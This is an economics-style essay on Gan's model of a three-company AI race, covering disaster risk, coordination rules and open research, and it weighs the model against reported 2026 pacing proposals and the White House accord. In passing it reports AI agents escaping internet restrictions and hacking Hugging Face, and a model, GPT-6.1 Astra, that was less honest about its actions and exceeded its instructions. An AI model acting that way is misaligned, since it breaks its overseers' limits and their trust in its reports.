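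When each company chooses for itself, all three put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of disaster. The common rule that is best for the three companies together lengthens this to 69 months and cuts the chance of disaster to about 6 percent.

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50 percent is also an assumption, since Gan set the strength of the contest so that companies would choose it. The model therefore shows what could explain a race this fast and how much a rule would change it, but it can't show that such a race will happen.

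This common rule is also close to a halt, because it leaves only 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research. Progress continues only because computing power keeps doubling, and by the end that share is more than all the computing power a company started with. Companies are unlikely to keep doubling their chips for almost six years while their models barely improve. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than 12 months, it would reduce the chance of disaster to 47 percent at best.

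### Two causes that multiply

A company in the race accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the hazard, added up over the whole period, by at least

*N* × [*r* + κπ(*N* − 1)/*N*].

Here *N* is the number of companies and *r* is the discount rate, 0.25 percent a month. κ, about 7.5 percent, is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning the prize, and π, one half, is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The bracket comes to 2.75 percent, and multiplying by three gives a required cut of 8.25 percent, compared with only 0.25 percent under a common rule.

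The second term in the bracket comes from the contest. A company that finishes earlier takes some of the chance of winning from its rivals, so the three companies gain nothing as a group. The multiplication by *N* comes from what Gan calls the hazard externality. A disaster destroys all three businesses, but the company that speeds up counts only the loss of its own business.

| Causes at work | Cut in hazard required for a month's delay | Share for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of disaster |
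|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (the race) | 8.25% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest from the race lowers the chance of disaster by 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule achieves, so by this measure the contest accounts for 91 percent of the extra danger. But if the companies first start taking each other's losses into account, the chance of disaster falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap.

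The answers differ because the two causes multiply each other's effects. Ignoring rivals' losses triples the incentive from both the prize and earlier profits, so removing either cause first also removes much of the other's effect. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest. If the chance of disaster at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent.

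An agreement to split the prize equally would remove the contest, while liability for rivals' losses would address the externality. In the baseline case, either remedy helps a great deal on its own, though less than a common rule.

### What one company can do alone

The next table shows what happens if one company limits its capability research and the other two respond as suits them.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of disaster | Chance if the limit bound all three |
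|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, a limit adopted by one company achieves less than a third of what it would achieve as a common rule. Rivals slow down only a little in response. If the prize were smaller, mild restraint by one company would make them speed up.

Gan's formulas also show why a promise to slow down together would not hold. If all three companies kept to 0.06 percent, each would have an expected payoff more than three times what it expects from the race. But if one of them secretly raised its share to 3.1 percent, it would finish about 32 months before the others, and its chance of the prize would rise from 33 to about 85 percent. Its expected payoff would rise by about 70 percent, even though the chance of disaster would rise from 6 to about 16 percent. Each rival's expected payoff would fall by nearly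 half.

The companies in Gan's model face a prisoner's dilemma they cannot escape, because they cannot react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies can watch and respond to each other, so some of them slow down without a binding rule.

### Open research and more companies

Gan finds one arrangement that slows the companies to the coordinated pace without a limit on speed. If each company immediately published every capability finding, all three would work from the same frontier. None could get ahead, so there would be no contest. The hazard externality would also disappear, because one company's extra research would bring the finish forward equally for all three and endanger them equally. The pace that suited one would therefore suit the others.

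In practice, companies are much less open than this. A company that delays publication keeps its head start until it publishes, and any research it keeps private revives the competition. Foreign developers could also use what it published, an effect the model leaves out. Companies would still have a competitive reason to keep their best findings private, so complete openness would probably need its own binding rule. The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic suggest that companies are becoming less open.

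In Gan's model, more companies make the race faster. When the number of companies rises from two to four, the share of computing power each puts into capability research rises from 11 percent to the maximum of 95 percent, and the chance of disaster rises from 53 to 81 percent. Each extra company is one more rival to take the prize from, and each company then takes into account a smaller part of the total loss. New companies in Gan's model bring their own chips, unlike those in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

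That result assumes the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each newcomer adds its own hazard, the companies may put less into capability research as their number grows. Even so, the total risk rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five.

### Where the fit fails

If the full-speed race would take less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes a 50 percent research share the best choice. The same 75 percent risk is then spread over fewer months, which makes each month more dangerous and delay less attractive. A company whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better by almost stopping or by going at full speed. If Gan instead keeps the contest at its baseline strength and lets the research share change, companies choose the 95 percent maximum. The forecasts that Gan cites for this period have medians of 9 to 18 months,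 so the model fails for some credible forecasts.

It also fails if the chance of disaster at full speed is below about 12 percent. The danger is then so small that impatience and the hazard externality would push companies past 50 percent even without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan reasonably argues that the figure for a full-speed race should be higher than an unconditional estimate, but this doesn't establish how much higher.

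The model also leaves out the money companies earn from customers during the race, and it does not let a company change its decision after seeing what the others do. Events in 2026 partly tested how much it matters to leave out such changes.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had reached the internet without permission and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

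The open letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. As the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted the ability to slow down later, not a slowdown now. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI also expressed support.

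In August OpenAI slowed down on its own. For two weeks it paused one kind of training on models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He proposed three steps: Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

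Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed the general idea, with Musk writing "Dario is right" and Hassabis calling the essay the "right path forward", according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Musk soon added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*.

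Later in September, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions. News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go beyond its instructions. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi urged Anthropic to reciprocate by holding back its own next top models. Anthropic released a mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that same day.

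The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised four layers of control: monitoring of their own models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they did not specify which auditor or tests they would use. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

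The accord sets no limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. Audits might still make companies do more safety work. If every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of disaster in the race would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. Companies would respond to the lower danger by racing harder, raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, which would keep the chance from falling further. With the same safety work and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1 percent.

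The companies kept releasing products. On 7 October Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI began rolling out a GPT-6 version of ChatGPT, and the next day Google announced a workplace agent, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November.

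Still, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they were going more slowly than they could. On 18 November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases". On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models.

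Amodei (2026) also asked for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* listed five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier itself. Under the proposed speed limit, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could block a release or a training run. The law would cover only frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language account.

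OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, asking developers to agree on capability thresholds and to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Altman and his co-author, Greg Brockman, gave governments no specific role and did not say what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

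### A cartel, or a safety standard?

Some critics called the September agreement among company heads a cartel. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported that others warned a slowdown could entrench the leading companies just as smaller ones were trying to catch up. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, argued that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let those companies "close the club" behind them. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions to build the biggest model may no longer be the best sales pitch. If so, a slower race would also please investors.

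The suspicion has some basis in theory. Gan's common rule is the one a cartel would choose, because it maximises the companies' joint payoff. But an ordinary cartel harms customers by selling them less at a higher price. In Gan's model, a slower race moves computing power from research to customers, who get more service now and better models later. The model has no prices, so it can't show whether customers gain overall or rule out that companies meeting to discuss pacing will end up discussing prices.

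Applying the law only to frontier companies partly answers the objection that it would protect incumbents. Restricting the leaders gives followers time to catch up, which a cartel would try to prevent. But a follower that caught up would have to pay for audits and evaluators, which the leaders could afford more easily. Whether the law protects incumbents therefore depends on factors such as the cost of compliance and who writes the tests.

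Companies that agree on a limit themselves may also be breaking the law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold as a useful form of cooperation, and lists restrictions on output among the things that worry American competition authorities. An agreed pause could also look like a restriction on output. Even if a court would eventually approve it, the chance of a lawsuit might deter companies from trying. Felstead suggests that Congress create safe harbours, modelled on existing law for joint research, and that regulators publish guidance on what they would allow.

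Amodei and Altman seem to disagree about how serious this obstacle is, but they were mostly talking about different things. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman said that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption or a law, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. His examples were independent auditors and written safety cases before training runs, which a company can adopt alone. A shared limit on speed is much harder to defend in court unless a statute requires it.

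### Would China catch up?

An American law would not bind China's developers. Amodei proposes to slow them by other means, including tighter chip controls and limits on China's remote use of data centres. These measures make Chinese cooperation harder to win. China has voiced concern, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), that the American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated effort to stop it catching up, and the accompanying export controls do little to dispel that concern.

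If American developers delayed each new generation of models by 60 to 90 days and Chinese developers kept their present speed, a seven-month American lead would last roughly two to four generations. That is a worst case, because older models could still help with research during each delay, and American developers would therefore lose less time than the delay itself. Chinese developers also learn a good deal from the American frontier, and would have less to learn if it advanced more slowly.

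Gan's model of the three companies includes no foreign developer, so it cannot settle the matter. It suggests that a single competitor not bound by a rule can undo much of the rule's benefit, though a competitor seven months behind is less dangerous than one that is level.

Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would be simpler to state than a limit on the pace of development, but it would give China more time to catch up unless China adopted one too.

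### What counts as speed

Gan's common rule limits the share of computing power that goes to capability research. An inspector would have to decide which experiments count as capability research, and much work on making models reliable also makes them more capable. The rule could also fail to account for a change in how productive the research is, such as the one METR found at Anthropic.

Amodei would rather limit capability directly. Under his plan, an expert agency would set thresholds, and companies could not pass them unless safety improved to match. He does not say what the thresholds should be. OpenAI prefers to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. According to Diario TI, Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's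 figures, because they come from its internal code.

A waiting period is easier to verify, since an evaluator inside the company can see when a model finished training and when researchers began using it. But somebody must decide which models are enough of an advance to trigger the wait, and which projects are exempt as safety work.

Release dates are the easiest thing to observe, and some people would slow only releases. The Observer's columnist compares AI models to drugs, which companies develop freely but cannot sell before testing. Testing models before sale would protect customers from a dangerous product, but it would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the company before any release.

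### What each model predicted

Any model in which companies would rather slow down together than all race predicts that they will ask for a rule, so the calls for one in September and November don't help us choose between the models. A better test is how the companies acted while they had no rule.

The accord went much as Gan would expect. The companies accepted audits but no limit on speed, and they kept releasing new models. The releases are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the work on a model released in October happened before the September promises. Cheap models such as Haiku 5.5 also don't advance the frontier.

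In Gan's model, companies never choose to slow down alone. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay are only weak evidence against it, because a small slowdown barely reduces a company's expected payoff. By Gan's formulas, a company that cut its capability research from 50 to 10 percent would finish about ten months after its rivals but lose only about 2 percent of its expected payoff, because the lower danger makes up for most of the lost chance of winning. A six-week delay would reduce the payoff far less. The model therefore gives stronger grounds for ruling out deep restraint by one company than mild restraint.

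The length of Anthropic's own waiting period fits this reading. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, but the company has adopted 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. For now, the company is willing to wait alone for about a sixth to a quarter of the time it would wait if its rivals had to do the same. Amodei says the period may grow.

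If Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium described the industry, one company's restraint should lead the others to hold back too. Anthropic's delay, two months after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, is some sign of this, but both companies released new top models in between. Google showed no visible response to either decision. Companies have little reason to match restraint they can't see, and OpenAI has complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

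Commercial self-interest is a simpler explanation for some of the caution. A model that deceives its users is a bad product, and accidentally hacking another company invites lawsuits. A company would avoid both even if it cared nothing about a shared disaster and expected no rival to follow. Altman described the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as part of the normal course of business.

State-centred accounts fit the fact that the most powerful objection to a slowdown came from the president and was about China. They are less accurate about who wanted to go faster. In RAND's model, governments set the pace and companies follow, but in September the companies asked for limits and the government declined to impose them.

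### A referee with a flag

A binding rule needs somebody to write it, inspect companies and punish the ones that cheat. In the earlier example, a company that secretly raised its research share to 3.1 percent gained the equivalent of nearly 40 percent of the prize. A fine would have to exceed that gain, and it would have to be twice as large if inspectors caught only half of all cheats. A government can also stop a cheating company's training run, which a rival company cannot do.

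A government with these powers would decide how fast frontier AI advances without competing in the company race for the prize of finishing first. In Gan's model, the common rule leaves each company with the same one-in-three chance of the prize, and whoever enforces the rule gets none of it. Amodei compares his plan with the regulation of aircraft and drugs, where governments can ground an airliner or refuse to approve a medicine without making either.

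To act as a referee, the government would have to apply the same limit to every company, which the June order against Anthropic did not do. A uniform law would also resolve most of the competition-law problem, because companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with each other.

Le Pogam objects that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it. The objection is fair for any agency that could stop a training run, especially when the government is also a customer. Such an agency could favour a company that supplies the armed forces or punish one that refuses to. Publishing its thresholds, giving written reasons and allowing appeals would limit this, though some evidence would have to stay secret.

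The American government would also be regulating a race between companies while competing in a race with China. It may not care whether OpenAI or Anthropic wins, but it cares very much whether an American company does. It would therefore consider China when setting the limit, and if it thought no lead was large enough, it could pass a binding law whose limit was too high to slow anyone down.
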